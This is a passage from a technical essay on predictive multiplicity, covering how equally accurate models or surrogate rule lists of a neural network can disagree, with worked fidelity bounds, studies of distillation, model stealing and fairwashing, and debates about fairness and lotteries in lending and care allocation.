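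Behzad and colleagues describe voting as a compromise, because the outvoted models still disagree, and reconciliation as a way to reach consensus. Reconciliation had a lower squared error than majority voting, but plain averaging clearly beat it on the one dataset where the models predicted a number. Reconciliation was also far less sensitive to bad models than voting. Two or three models that guessed at random were enough to make voting unreliable, while reconciliation still worked as long as one good model remained. This advantage matters less for a Rashomon set, which has no bad models.

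In January 2026, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, adapted the idea to sets of 25 models. They start with the pairs that disagree most and use held-out cases to find out which model is worse in the disputed region. They then shift that model's predictions partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25 models:

shift = λ × (observed share − model's average) + (1 − λ) × (average of all models − model's average)

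If a model's predictions average 60% in a region where the outcome occurred in 35% of cases, and all the models together average 45% there, setting λ = 0.5 lowers that model's predictions by 20 points, to an average of 40%. The procedure keeps a shift only if the shift reduces the squared error by enough, and then applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction.

They add two further methods. Local patching checks one model at a time. If the model's errors on held-out cases similar to a new case mostly go in one direction, the method shifts the model's prediction for the new case the other way. Outlier correction reverses a training label when the models on average strongly contradict it, then retrains the models. The table compares the results with averaging the 25 models. Disagreement is the share of test cases on which two models' probabilities differ by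 more than five percentage points, averaged over all pairs of models.

| Task | Local patching: disagreement / accuracy | Pairwise reconciliation: disagreement / accuracy | All three methods: disagreement / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism (COMPAS) | −18.9% / −1.8% | −99.8% / −0.7% | −99.0% / −0.7% |
| Income above $50,000 | −40.0% / −0.5% | −99.7% / +0.3% | −98.8% / +0.3% |
| Same address a year ago | −20.8% / −0.8% | −90.5% / +1.0% | −87.7% / +0.9% |
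| Commute over 20 minutes | −21.9% / −4.2% | −96.1% / +2.6% | −95.6% / +2.4% |

Pairwise reconciliation removed nearly all the disagreement with little or no loss of accuracy. Voting cannot reduce the measured disagreement, because it leaves the 25 models unchanged. On COMPAS, drawing a model at random for each person reduced accuracy by 3.3%, more than any other method did.

Some of the agreement is built into the method, since every correction with λ below 1 pulls a model towards the group's average. Haghighat and colleagues also acknowledge that reconciliation cannot find an error that all the models share, because the models don't disagree about it. Outlier correction is harder to defend for data about people. If every model rates a defendant as low-risk and the defendant is rearrested, the record may be correct, and reversing it would then erase a real rearrest. On COMPAS, pairwise reconciliation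 with outlier correction cut the disagreement by 57%, much less than pairwise reconciliation alone did.

As a last step, they suggest training one simple, readable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. Several simple models might imitate them equally well, in which case the conflict would return.

### What a refused applicant is owed

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whom an equally accurate model would have accepted. Black and colleagues argue that the lender can no longer justify the refusal by saying it chose the most accurate model, which was a good answer only while everyone assumed there was just one. If there are several and some accept the applicant, accuracy can't explain why the lender used one that doesn't. The refusal may still be correct, since the applicant might well default, but the lender should give a reason for its choice of model. Kim points out that nobody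 is entitled to a particular model. In Black and colleagues' view, the lender still owes a reason, because choosing by accuracy doesn't commit it to a particular decision about any applicant either.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that an arbitrary decision is not normally a wrong in itself. An employer with odd hiring criteria does an applicant little harm if other employers have different ones. The harm comes when every employer buys the same software and the same people are shut out everywhere. Suppose half of the good models would accept an applicant. If ten employers each draw a model independently, the chance that all ten refuse is about one in a thousand. If they all share one model drawn from that set, the chance is one in two. Creel and Hellman therefore recommend that decision-makers choose at random among the good models.

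Black and colleagues reply that American credit laws protect people from arbitrary decisions by any lender, no matter how many other lenders there are. These laws are better evidence of what legislators feared than of what is morally wrong. Black and colleagues concede that the laws usually require a lender only to explain a refusal, not to justify how it decides.

Part of the dispute is about the word "arbitrary". Black and colleagues use it for a choice that someone makes without thought, perhaps without knowing there was a choice, so they don't count a deliberate, documented random draw as arbitrary. For Creel and Hellman, a choice is arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's purposes. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang, Creel and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using a model from the Rashomon set can't be arbitrary in this sense, although it may be unfair for other reasons,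 such as its use on a large scale. Careful documentation lets the lender give a reason for its method, but an equally accurate model would still have accepted the applicant, and whether the reason is enough depends on how good it is.

The two positions also favour different remedies. In a study of 500,000 credit files that Black and colleagues cite, 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Citron and Pasquale take this as evidence of arbitrary scoring. On Creel and Hellman's view, the disagreement gives someone with one bad score a chance elsewhere. If the bureaus reconciled their models, they would remove both the inconsistency and the second chance. Reconciliation could still be worthwhile if it made the scores more accurate, but any remaining error would affect a person at every lender.

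### Scarce places and lotteries

When there are more qualified people than places, even perfect knowledge of who is qualified would not settle who gets a place. For example, there are about 3.3 million ways to fill ten jobs from 25 qualified applicants. Jain and colleagues call this allocation multiplicity and argue that searching for a fairer model covers only a small part of these possibilities. Institutions usually give the places to the people with the highest scores, and all the good models may underrate the same people because they were trained on the same flawed data.

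Jain and colleagues simulated a hospital that selects patients for a care programme, using partly synthetic records. Patients counted as qualified if they would have enough chronic illnesses in the coming year. In one setting, about a third of the patients were qualified and there were places for a quarter. They divided the average number of illnesses among selected Black patients by the average among selected White patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. They produced near-best models in four ways. The lowest ratios from these methods averaged between 1.12 and 1.19, although an equally good selection with a ratio of 0.86 existed. Depending on the method, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models.

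A hospital that searched for its least discriminatory model would therefore have fallen well short of the fairest selection. But the researchers built that selection knowing who later became ill, which no hospital knows when it decides. The gap shows how much fairer selections might be with better information, and Jain and colleagues accept that such selections may be hard to find with the information now available.

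One moral argument for lotteries is that fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two patients have equally strong claims to one place, they should have equal chances of getting it, whereas a strict ranking always gives it to whoever scores slightly higher. A refused patient may object that chance is no reason, but a defender can reply that no better reason exists when the claims are equal. This argument doesn't apply to decisions where nothing is rationed. A court can judge any number of defendants "low risk", so judging one that way doesn't reduce another's chance.

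Jain and colleagues tested a partial lottery that gives three-quarters of the places to the highest scorers and fills the rest at random from the next-ranked patients, with two candidates for each remaining place. The lottery reduced the share of places that went to qualified patients by only about 1%. In the setting above, the benefits were small too. The lowest ratio was 1.11, and a patient had a 94% chance of getting the same result in two draws, compared with 95–99% for two models from the Rashomon set. With places for half of the patients, that chance fell to 89%.

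### What affected people prefer

Meyer and colleagues surveyed 358 American online workers about tasks such as detecting tumours, selecting tax returns for audit and upgrading airline passengers. Participants rated a model's fairness, learned that an equally good model disagreed with it on some cases, and rated it again. The average rating didn't fall. Participants became slightly less confident that the outcomes would be good and fair, but slightly more willing to accept the use of a model. Meyer and colleagues suggest that participants may not have fully understood the problem, or that Creel and Hellman are right that only systematic exclusion is unfair.

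Participants had much firmer views about the remedies. Choosing between two at a time, they picked a decision by a human expert 79.5% of the times it was offered, and a random outcome only 27.9% of the time. The preference for a human expert was stronger when the stakes were high. Participants also disliked keeping the original model's decision, but a more complex model was fairly popular.

The result for human experts is weaker than it looks, because the survey described both models as agreeing with human experts equally often. That made the expert the standard of correctness, so participants would naturally want the expert to decide. The cases were also hypothetical, and Meyer and colleagues expect that people would give lower fairness ratings if they learned that their own verdict was in dispute.

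Participants' dislike of chance is harder to explain away. For someone who faces a system only once, a random decision is as unpredictable as one made by a single unexamined model, but participants usually preferred the model. They may have imagined dealing with the system repeatedly, or valued being able to hold someone to a fixed rule. But when they proposed their own solutions before seeing the list, many suggested a random draw for airline upgrades, where seats are scarce and little is at stake.

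## How far can equally faithful surrogates of one network disagree?

If two surrogates of one network disagree about a case, an analyst can run the case through the network to see which one matches its output, a check that a bank doesn't have when two loan models disagree about a new applicant. But an analyst who has extracted only one surrogate won't know that another would have disagreed. A high fidelity score limits how many cases equally faithful surrogates can disagree on, but it doesn't identify those cases.

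### Fidelity in place of accuracy

A surrogate's target is the network's verdict, so the formulas for accurate models still apply if N(x), the network's verdict on case x, replaces the label. The fidelity of a surrogate g on n test cases is

f(g) = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = N(xᵢ)]

The baseline g₀ is the surrogate the analyst would normally report. If G is the class of surrogates under consideration, such as rule lists with at most five rules, the Rashomon set is

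S(ε) = { g in G : f(g) ≥ f(g₀) − ε }

Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that exact methods for fitting small trees and rule lists can also fit surrogates if the network's outputs replace the true labels. Programs that list every good decision tree should therefore also be able to list every good surrogate tree.

The tolerance ε needs a different justification here. For a loan model, it allows for the uncertainty from having a limited number of labelled cases. A network can label as many cases as the analyst supplies, so this uncertainty can become very small. However, someone has to write or generate those cases, and artificial ones may not resemble real ones. An analyst may also accept slightly lower fidelity to get a shorter rule list. Even at zero tolerance, surrogates can tie, as the four linear classifiers did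 when each got a different corner of the square wrong.

The limit on discrepancy carries over too. Wherever two surrogates with fidelities f₁ and f₂ differ, at least one of them misses, meaning that it differs from the network, so the share of cases on which they differ is at most

(1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂)

Craven and Shavlik's tree for heart disease matched its network on 94.1% of patients, so another tree of equal fidelity could disagree with it on at most 11.8% of them.

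The limit applies only to pairs of surrogates. Across a larger set, ambiguity can still reach 100%, as it can with accurate models. For example, twenty surrogates with 95% fidelity could each disagree with the network on a separate 5% of the cases.

### When the misses are hard cases

Suppose hard cases make up a share q of the test set. A surrogate of fidelity f misses a share 1 − f of all cases. If every miss is a hard case, the misses make up (1 − f)/q of the hard cases, so the surrogate's fidelity on hard cases is at least

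1 − (1 − f)/q

If the result is zero or negative, overall fidelity guarantees nothing about the hard cases. The table shows the guaranteed minimum for several values.

| Overall fidelity | 5% of cases are hard | 10% are hard | 20% are hard | 50% are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | none | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | none | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |

To guarantee 95% fidelity on hard cases that make up a tenth of the test set, a surrogate needs an overall fidelity of 99.5%.

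Suppose a test set has 1,000 moral cases, 100 of them hard, and two surrogates each have a fidelity of 95%, so each misses 50 cases. How often they contradict each other depends on which cases each one misses. The figures in the rows with random misses are averages.

| Where each surrogate's 50 misses fall | Conflicts among all 1,000 cases | Conflicts among the 100 hard cases | Each surrogate's fidelity on hard cases |
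|---|---|---|---|
| On 50 hard cases, with no overlap between the surrogates | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| On 50 hard cases picked at random for each surrogate | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| On the same 50 hard cases | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| On 50 cases picked at random from all 1,000 | 95 | 9.5 | 95% |

In the first row, the surrogates disagree with each other on every hard case. In the third, they agree on all 1,000 cases, and both differ from the network on the same 50. Each surrogate's fidelity on hard cases is 50% in both rows, so agreement between surrogates is no evidence that they match the network.

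If only 50 of the 1,000 cases are hard, a surrogate with 95% fidelity can differ from the network on all of them. Another surrogate with the same fidelity might match the network on every hard case and differ on 50 easy ones.

These are worst cases, but there is reason to expect misses to cluster in small groups, because methods that extract surrogates often minimise the share of misses plus a penalty for complexity. Suppose each leaf of a tree adds two percentage points to the penalty. A leaf that corrected 15 of the 1,000 verdicts would raise fidelity by only 1.5 points, so the method would leave it out and the tree would get all 15 cases wrong. Other trees extracted with the same penalty may well leave out the same leaf and get the same cases wrong. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) similarly warns that a surrogate for a network's whole domain may smooth away regions where the network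 behaves differently, and it advises analysts to flag the regions where such a surrogate is unreliable.

### Asking the network

If two surrogates disagree about a case and only two verdicts are possible, exactly one of them matches the network. Running the network once on that case shows which one, and nobody has to decide whether the act is wrong. If a third verdict such as "unclear" is possible, the surrogates might both fail to match the network, but the same run would reveal that.

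Knowing the network's answer for one case doesn't show which surrogate to trust on the next. Equally faithful surrogates, like equally accurate models, are each right on half of the cases they disagree about. In the first row of the table, each surrogate matches the network on 50 of the 100 hard cases, so an analyst who picked one after a single test would still be wrong about the other 50.

A majority vote among surrogates is a poor substitute for running the case through the network. Suppose the analyst extracts three surrogates, A, B and C, and compares each with the network on 1,000 cases, 100 of them hard. Each has 95% fidelity, so it misses 50 cases. If A and B both miss one group of 25 hard cases, B and C another 25, and A and C a third 25, the majority vote is wrong on all 75. Its fidelity is only 92.5%, and it disagrees with the network on three-quarters of the hard cases.

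The analyst can also measure fidelity on the hard cases directly, which makes the worst-case formula unnecessary. This requires deciding which cases are hard and collecting enough of them. If a surrogate matches the network on 90 of 100 hard cases, the standard error is three percentage points; with 1,000 cases and the same match rate, it would be about one point. The analyst also needs access to the network. If its owner has replaced the network or doesn't let outsiders run cases on it, an auditor may have only the surrogate and its overall fidelity score.

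### An old criterion: consistency

Researchers considered whether extracted rules should agree before the term "predictive multiplicity" existed. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and traced the first method to 1988. By the 1990s, there were enough competing methods that researchers needed a common way to judge them. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four criteria for rule quality: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those extracted under different training sessions classify the test cases in the same way. They are more comprehensible when there are fewer of them and each has fewer conditions.

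Rule sets are consistent in this sense if they give the same verdicts, even if they are worded differently. Requiring consistency of a method means allowing no predictive multiplicity among the rule sets it produces.

The phrase "different training sessions" leaves open what changes between sessions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues take it to mean that someone trains the network again. The rules may then conflict because the networks conflict, even if the extraction method is perfect. If two networks disagree on a share d of cases and their surrogates have fidelities f₁ and f₂, the surrogates disagree on a share between

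d − (1 − f₁) − (1 − f₂) and d + (1 − f₁) + (1 − f₂)

For example, if the networks disagree on 10% of cases and each surrogate has 98% fidelity, the surrogates must disagree on at least 6% of cases and may disagree on up to 14%. A method that reproduced each network exactly would fail the consistency test on 10% of cases, while a method that always returned the rule "every act is wrong" would pass it. *Interpretability and Explainability*, a 2020 survey, also acknowledges that consistency between explanations of different models may be hard to attain because of the Rashomon effect. To measure how far the surrogates of one network disagree, the analyst must keep the network fixed and repeat only the extraction.

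### Rules for use and rules for understanding

Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, objected that the four criteria mix two goals. When the network misclassifies a case, a rule set that copies the mistake gains fidelity and loses accuracy, and one that corrects it does the reverse. Zhou had seen this with an algorithm that gave high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and moderate fidelity and high accuracy in another. Several researchers had also found that their extracted rules were more accurate than the network. Raising those rules to 100% fidelity would have lowered their accuracy to the network's.

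On Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease records, the network and the tree disagreed on 5.9% of patients. If there are only two possible verdicts, their accuracies imply that only the network was right for 4.3% of patients and only the tree for 1.6%. That 1.6% is an improvement for a doctor who wants correct diagnoses, but an error for an analyst who wants to describe the network.

Zhou therefore separates rule extraction *using* neural networks from rule extraction *for* neural networks. The first uses the network only as a tool for finding an accurate and readable model, so fidelity shouldn't count. The second aims to understand how the trained network works, so accuracy shouldn't count. Rules that are more accurate than the network are even undesirable here, because they don't show how it behaves. Zhou keeps consistency as a criterion for both.

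Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007) argued in *Inconsistency* that consistency was overvalued. They extracted rules with evolutionary algorithms, which start from random candidates and improve them by selection and variation. Each run may therefore end with different rules, which other researchers saw as the main drawback of such algorithms. Johansson and colleagues worked with ensembles, groups of neural networks that decide jointly, and could normally extract several different rule sets from the same ensemble, all with high and similar accuracy. They questioned why any one rule set should then be considered superior, and concluded that having several good descriptions is an advantage.

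In their second experiment, they used the inconsistency by extracting many trees from an ensemble and combining them to estimate probabilities. If every run had produced the same tree, combining them would have added no information.

The argument is convincing for rule extraction using networks. A bank that wants a readable and accurate rule may choose whichever of several its staff find easiest to apply. The argument is weaker for rule extraction for networks, because two rule sets that classify a case differently can't both match the network's output for it. Johansson and colleagues also judged the rule sets by accuracy, and equally accurate rule sets may differ in fidelity. If a network is 90% accurate, and so are two rule sets, one could match the network on every case and the other on only 80%.

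They also used a stricter idea of consistency than the 1995 criterion, one that required similar rules as well as the same classifications. Different rules can produce the same classifications, as rules A and B did for acts 1 to 8. Finding several different rule sets therefore doesn't show how many verdicts conflict.

### Do more samples make extracted trees agree?

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) used artificial cases to make extracted trees more stable. Its algorithm first estimates how the features are distributed in the real data. At each branch of the tree, it draws new cases that would reach that branch, classifies them with the model, and chooses the question that best separates the classes. Older methods drew cases from the whole distribution and discarded those that didn't reach the branch, which left few cases for the lower parts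 of the tree.

As the number of samples grows, the extracted tree provably approaches T*, the tree the algorithm would build with unlimited samples. For any small share ε, enough samples make it very likely that the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least 1 − ε of all cases. Two runs that both meet this bound disagree with each other on at most 2ε of cases. The proof assumes that no two questions tie for best at any branch.

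To see how quickly this happens, Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a model that predicts diabetes risk. The model was a random forest, not a neural network, but the extraction algorithm treats both as black boxes. For every pair of trees, they counted the corresponding branches that split on the same feature at the same cut-off.

| Samples | Matching branches, Bastani and colleagues' method | Matching branches, older method |
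|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 52% | 22% |
| 20,000 | 67% | 25% |

Even with ten times as many samples, a third of the branches still differed. This measures differences in structure, so the share of conflicting predictions may have been much smaller.

*Approximation Trees* extended the same idea by raising the limit on artificial cases to a million per branch. In a simulation with random forests, five-level trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases. Raising the limit from 10,000 to a million hardly changed this figure but made the trees much more stable. All 100 extractions from one forest produced the same structure only when the limit was a million. With lower limits, one forest therefore had several surrogates with different structures but about the same fidelity. At 95% fidelity, any two of them could have disagreed on up to 10% of cases.

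The same paper tried the method on an 88-question screening questionnaire for severe depression, using answers from 836 people. With up to 500,000 artificial cases per branch, 86 of 100 extractions produced the same tree, which needs at most five questions per patient. The tree agreed with the forest about 90% of the time. If a tenth of the patients were borderline, it could reach that figure while disagreeing with the forest on all of them.

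More samples therefore make the tree more repeatable but not necessarily more faithful. In Bastani and colleagues' theorem, the trees approach T*, which may be too small to reproduce many of the original model's predictions. Repeating a stable extraction then gives the same errors each time, as in the table row where both surrogates miss the same 50 hard cases.

*Approximation Trees* draws a distinction close to Zhou's. A tree that replaces the original model explains its own predictions, even if chance determined part of its structure. But if an analyst uses the tree to learn about the original model, repeating the extraction should give the same tree. Later methods have also aimed for repeatable structure. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) estimates how often different samples would lead to each possible question at a branch,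 and chooses the most frequent one.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*, treat fidelity and stability as separate properties. Their trees divide the cases into regions and fit a simple linear model in each. To measure stability, they compare trees built from slightly different data by the Rand index, which is the share of all pairs of cases that both trees put in the same region or both put in different regions. Suppose one tree puts cases 1 and 2 in one region and cases 3 and 4 in another, while a second tree puts cases 1, 2 and 3 together and case 4 on its own. The trees match on three of the six pairs, so the index is 0.5. But if both trees label all four cases "wrong", none of their verdicts conflict. Stability measures of this kind help someone who wants to read the tree, but they don't replace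 a count of conflicting verdicts.

The Rashomon effect has also influenced the design of newer methods. *CFIRE* (2025) builds a set of rules for a whole model from explanations of its individual predictions. It can work with several explanation techniques, because different techniques give different explanations of the same prediction. The design also requires equally good rules for equally good models, even when those models reach the same prediction for different reasons. Rules that meet this requirement can still conflict on some cases, because it covers only their quality.

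### Surrogates that match exactly

Two surrogates with 100% fidelity can't disagree on the cases used to measure it. *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) shows that every classifier has a decision tree, possibly a large one, that matches it on every case of a given dataset. The paper also notes that the tree and the classifier may disagree outside the dataset. Two such trees can therefore contradict each other there, as the rules with cut-offs at £50 and £500 did about damage of £200.

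A surrogate has to match the original model on every possible input to rule out such conflicts. Vidal and Ferry describe a method that achieves this for random forests and similar groups of trees by converting the group into the smallest single tree that always makes the same prediction. Finding this tree is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to such a group is NP-hard, although checking whether two single trees are equivalent is easy. Exact surrogates can differ in structure but always make the same predictions.

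Vidal and Ferry also describe the compromise of requiring an exact match only on plausible inputs or in a region of interest. For moral cases, that region might be the hard ones. An analyst could get a perfect match on 100 known hard cases by adding an exception to the rule list for each one it misses. But these exceptions wouldn't help with a new hard case, and two lists repaired this way could still disagree about it.

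## How closely do surrogates follow the network in practice?

In published experiments, surrogates built to copy a neural network usually make the same prediction as the network on about 80% to 95% of test cases. They fall short of full agreement even when a perfect copy is possible, and they often match a network they weren't built to copy nearly as well. Some match the network on familiar inputs but diverge from it on new ones. Because many surrogates have similar fidelity, whoever chooses among them can influence the predictions.

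### Copying a network of the same design

A rule list may fail to reproduce some of a network's predictions because it is too short to express them. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, made the first careful test of whether copies still fall short without that obstacle. They used knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, is trained to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. For each training image, an algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its class probabilities closer to the teacher's. The main experiments did not use the true labels. Students are usually smaller than their teachers, but many of these had the same design, so a perfect copy was possible.

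Earlier research had mostly judged students by accuracy, but Stanton and colleagues also measured fidelity. The table shows their results for students that copied a single network and students that copied the averaged output of five.

| Task | Classes | Fidelity to one network | Fidelity to five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | over 99% | – |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 77% | 86% |
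| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 85.5% | 88.4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 2 | 86.5% | 90.8% |

Only the student trained on digits matched its teacher almost perfectly. That teacher was a very small network, and the student was trained on hundreds of thousands of images. On CIFAR-100, 86% was the best result among many variations of the training images. The 77% comes from a small network that copied another with the same design. Having more classes gives a student more ways to disagree with its teacher, but the student still disagreed on 13.5% of the film reviews, which had only two classes.

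Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause of the gap. Doubling the student's depth raised its fidelity by only two or three percentage points, so size wasn't the main problem. Adding more images helped a little on the test set but made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training images. With 50,000 artificial images added, a student with the same architecture as its teacher matched it on only 95% of the images it had trained on. In the experiment with small networks, training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 raised agreement on the training images only from 79% to 83%.

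The student could have matched the teacher perfectly by having the same weights. When the researchers started the student more than about a third of the way from random weights to the teacher's final ones, it reached nearly 100% agreement on the training images. When it started further away, training settled on a worse solution. They conclude that students fail to match the teacher mainly because the training algorithm doesn't find the perfect solution. Small trees and rule lists don't have this problem, because exact methods can find the most faithful surrogate.

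### Would another network match as well?

A fidelity of 86% is hard to interpret without knowing how often unrelated models agree. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three unrelated models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The second and third must agree on at least 70% of cases, because both are right on at least that many. The first and third can agree on at most 60%. The second model agrees with the third more often because it is more accurate than the first, not because it is a better copy.

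As a control, they therefore trained another student by the same procedure to copy a different teacher, and measured how often it agreed with the first teacher. If the control student matches the first teacher as well as the student trained to copy it, the agreement comes from being good at the task and doesn't show successful copying. The control students often matched the first teacher nearly as well as the students trained to copy it.

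Two separate experiments suggest the same for ImageNet. The student that copied one network agreed with it on 85.5% of the photographs. In the 2020 experiment by D'Amour's team, pairs of networks that differed only in their random seeds agreed on 84%, although neither had copied the other. The networks in both experiments were about 75% accurate. The two teams trained their networks differently, so the comparison is loose, but copying seems to have added little to the agreement that two good networks have anyway.

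The control matters to anyone who wants to attribute a surrogate's verdict to a particular network. Suppose that networks A and B disagree on a share d of cases, and that there are only two possible verdicts. Where A and B agree, a surrogate matches both or neither. Where they disagree, it matches exactly one. If it sides with A on a share p of the disputed cases, its fidelities to the two networks differ by

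f(A) − f(B) = d × (2p − 1)

For example, suppose A and B disagree on 10% of cases, and a surrogate of A has a fidelity of 95% to A and 94% to B. Then the surrogate matches A on only 55% of the cases where A and B disagree (p = 55%), which are the cases where it matters which network one is describing. Most of the 95% fidelity comes from cases on which A and B agree, so it is weaker evidence about A than it sounds.

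The formula also applies to the simple surrogates that Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested on American census records in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They fitted a logistic regression to a neural network that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The surrogate matched the network on 95% of cases. It also matched a random forest on 95% of cases and two other models on 94% and 93%, though none of these three models had been used to fit it. Because it matched the network and the forest equally often, it must have agreed with the network on about half of the cases where those two disagreed. This estimate is rough because the published figures are rounded. The researchers had also limited how unequally the surrogate could treat men and women, but the limit was close to the network's own level of inequality, so it probably changed few predictions.

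### Language models that copy language models

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distinguish agreement on answers from agreement on reasoning in language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, they trained students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to copy larger models and tested them on 19 sets of reasoning and instruction tasks. Copying improved the smallest students by up to 10% on average. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, small students gave the same final answer as a 14-billion-parameter teacher up to 89.1% of the time on one and up to 94.5% on the other.

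Copying may not explain much of this high agreement. An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so two competent models will usually agree on it, and the study has no control with a different teacher. On the word problems with 94.5% agreement, students that agreed more with their teachers also tended to perform worse (rank correlation −0.63). On most of the other sets, the correlation between agreement and performance was weak.

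Ramesh and colleagues also compared the written reasoning behind the answers. How closely a student's reasoning resembled the teacher's had almost no correlation with how well the student did. They conclude that a student can learn to solve a task without adopting the teacher's way of reasoning. The measure mostly compares wording, so some of the differences may be paraphrases. Even so, agreement on a verdict is poor evidence that two models reached it for the same reasons, which matters if an analyst wants to quote a surrogate's rule as the network's reason for classifying an act as wrong.

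### Stolen models and their near-copies

People also copy models to steal them. A company may charge customers to run inputs through its model, and a thief can train a copy on the outputs. Security researchers usually judge the theft by the copy's fidelity. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) asked how much copies of similar fidelity could differ in their verdicts.

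They trained one target network for each dataset on 60% of the data, and used another 20% to extract a copy with the same design, using two standard attacks. To get more copies without much extra computation, they applied dropout to the extracted one, randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units. For most tasks they drew 5,000 variants at each dropout rate. They computed ambiguity and discrepancy with the extracted copy as the baseline. The ranges below cover both attacks.

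| Task | Dropout rates | Fidelity | Ambiguity | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 1–3% | mostly above 85% | 20–74% | 8–10% |
| In employment | 1–3% | about 95% | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Same address a year ago | 1–3% | above 94% | 40–100% | near 0 |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | 1–10% | about 96% | 30–74% | below 4.4% |
| Sentiment of financial news | 1–3% | 92–94% | 14–32% | – |

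Baltz and colleagues conclude that high fidelity doesn't make a stolen model interchangeable with its target. The low discrepancies support a more cautious reading, since no single variant changed more than 4.4% of the X-ray verdicts. An X-ray counts as ambiguous if even one variant changes its verdict, which can easily happen with 5,000 random variants. At the highest dropout rate, over 70% of the X-rays were ambiguous, but on average at most about 6% of the variants can have changed the verdict on each of them (4.4% divided by a little over 70%).

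The researchers regard their figures as conservative because all the variants stay close to one extracted copy, and a new extraction might differ more. That is a fair point about the range of possible copies, but a second extraction wouldn't normally produce a network with some units switched off at random. The figures therefore don't show how often two separate extractions would conflict.

The study also can't show whether a copy is closer to its target than other good models are, because each dataset had only one target. Testing this would require a second network trained independently on the same task, as in Stanton and colleagues' control. Near-perfect fidelity can be easy to reach when a network predicts "same address" for almost everyone, since any model that does the same will agree with it on nearly every case. The evidence from images and census records suggests that copies are at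 best somewhat closer to their targets than other good models are, and sometimes no closer.

### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Analysts usually measure a surrogate's fidelity on cases that resemble the training data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether fidelity holds on cases that differ from it in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified parts of the network itself, as many researchers do to make a network easier to understand, rather than building surrogates from scratch.

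The researchers first studied small language models trained on text with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had to produce the closing bracket that matched the right opening one. The researchers then simplified the network's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier symbols affect the next prediction. In one version, they compressed the vectors that attention uses to as few as four dimensions.

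The compressed network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On patterns absent from the training texts, it diverged considerably from the original, which was still almost always right. A different simplification, which let each prediction draw on only one earlier symbol, stayed close to the original on new patterns but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. A simplified model can therefore make a network look worse or better on new inputs than it is.

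The bracket experiments suggest a reason. The compressed network kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original network used on new patterns. The coarse information was enough for familiar patterns, so measuring fidelity on them couldn't reveal the loss.

The effect also appeared in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. The researchers trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions matched the original less often on the new languages. The match was worst when predicting names that had already appeared in the code, where simplifying one component reduced agreement to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code that was more deeply nested than the training code.

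These simplified models contain most of the original network, but a rule list contains none of it, so there is even less reason to expect a rule list to match the network on unfamiliar cases. If the test set consists of everyday acts, the rule list's fidelity score is weak evidence that it will match the network on an unusual dilemma.

How to check that a surrogate works the same way as the network was still an open problem in November 2026. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for the readable stand-ins that researchers now build for large language models. Two networks can produce the same output by different internal steps, so a stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original lacks, or lack some that the original has. Researchers who find no mechanism for deception in the stand-in therefore can't conclude that the original has none.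 Barez and colleagues recommend the interchange intervention as one check. The researcher takes an internal value from the network's run on one input, inserts it into a run on another input, and tests whether the output changes as the stand-in predicts. This is stricter than comparing outputs, but it needs access to the network's internals.

### Choosing a surrogate for its verdicts

Someone can also deliberately exploit the differences between surrogates by explaining an unfair model with a surrogate that makes it look fairer. This is called fairwashing. For example, a lender accused of discrimination might publish a short list of rules that matches most of its model's decisions but treats men and women more equally than the model does.

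Aïvodji and colleagues measured how much fidelity this costs. Their four datasets covered income, bank marketing, recidivism (the COMPAS records) and credit-card default. On each they trained four complex models, including a neural network. They then fitted logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees to the models' verdicts on a group of people who might demand an explanation. The search was for the surrogate that

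minimises disagreement with the model, subject to unfairness ≤ ε

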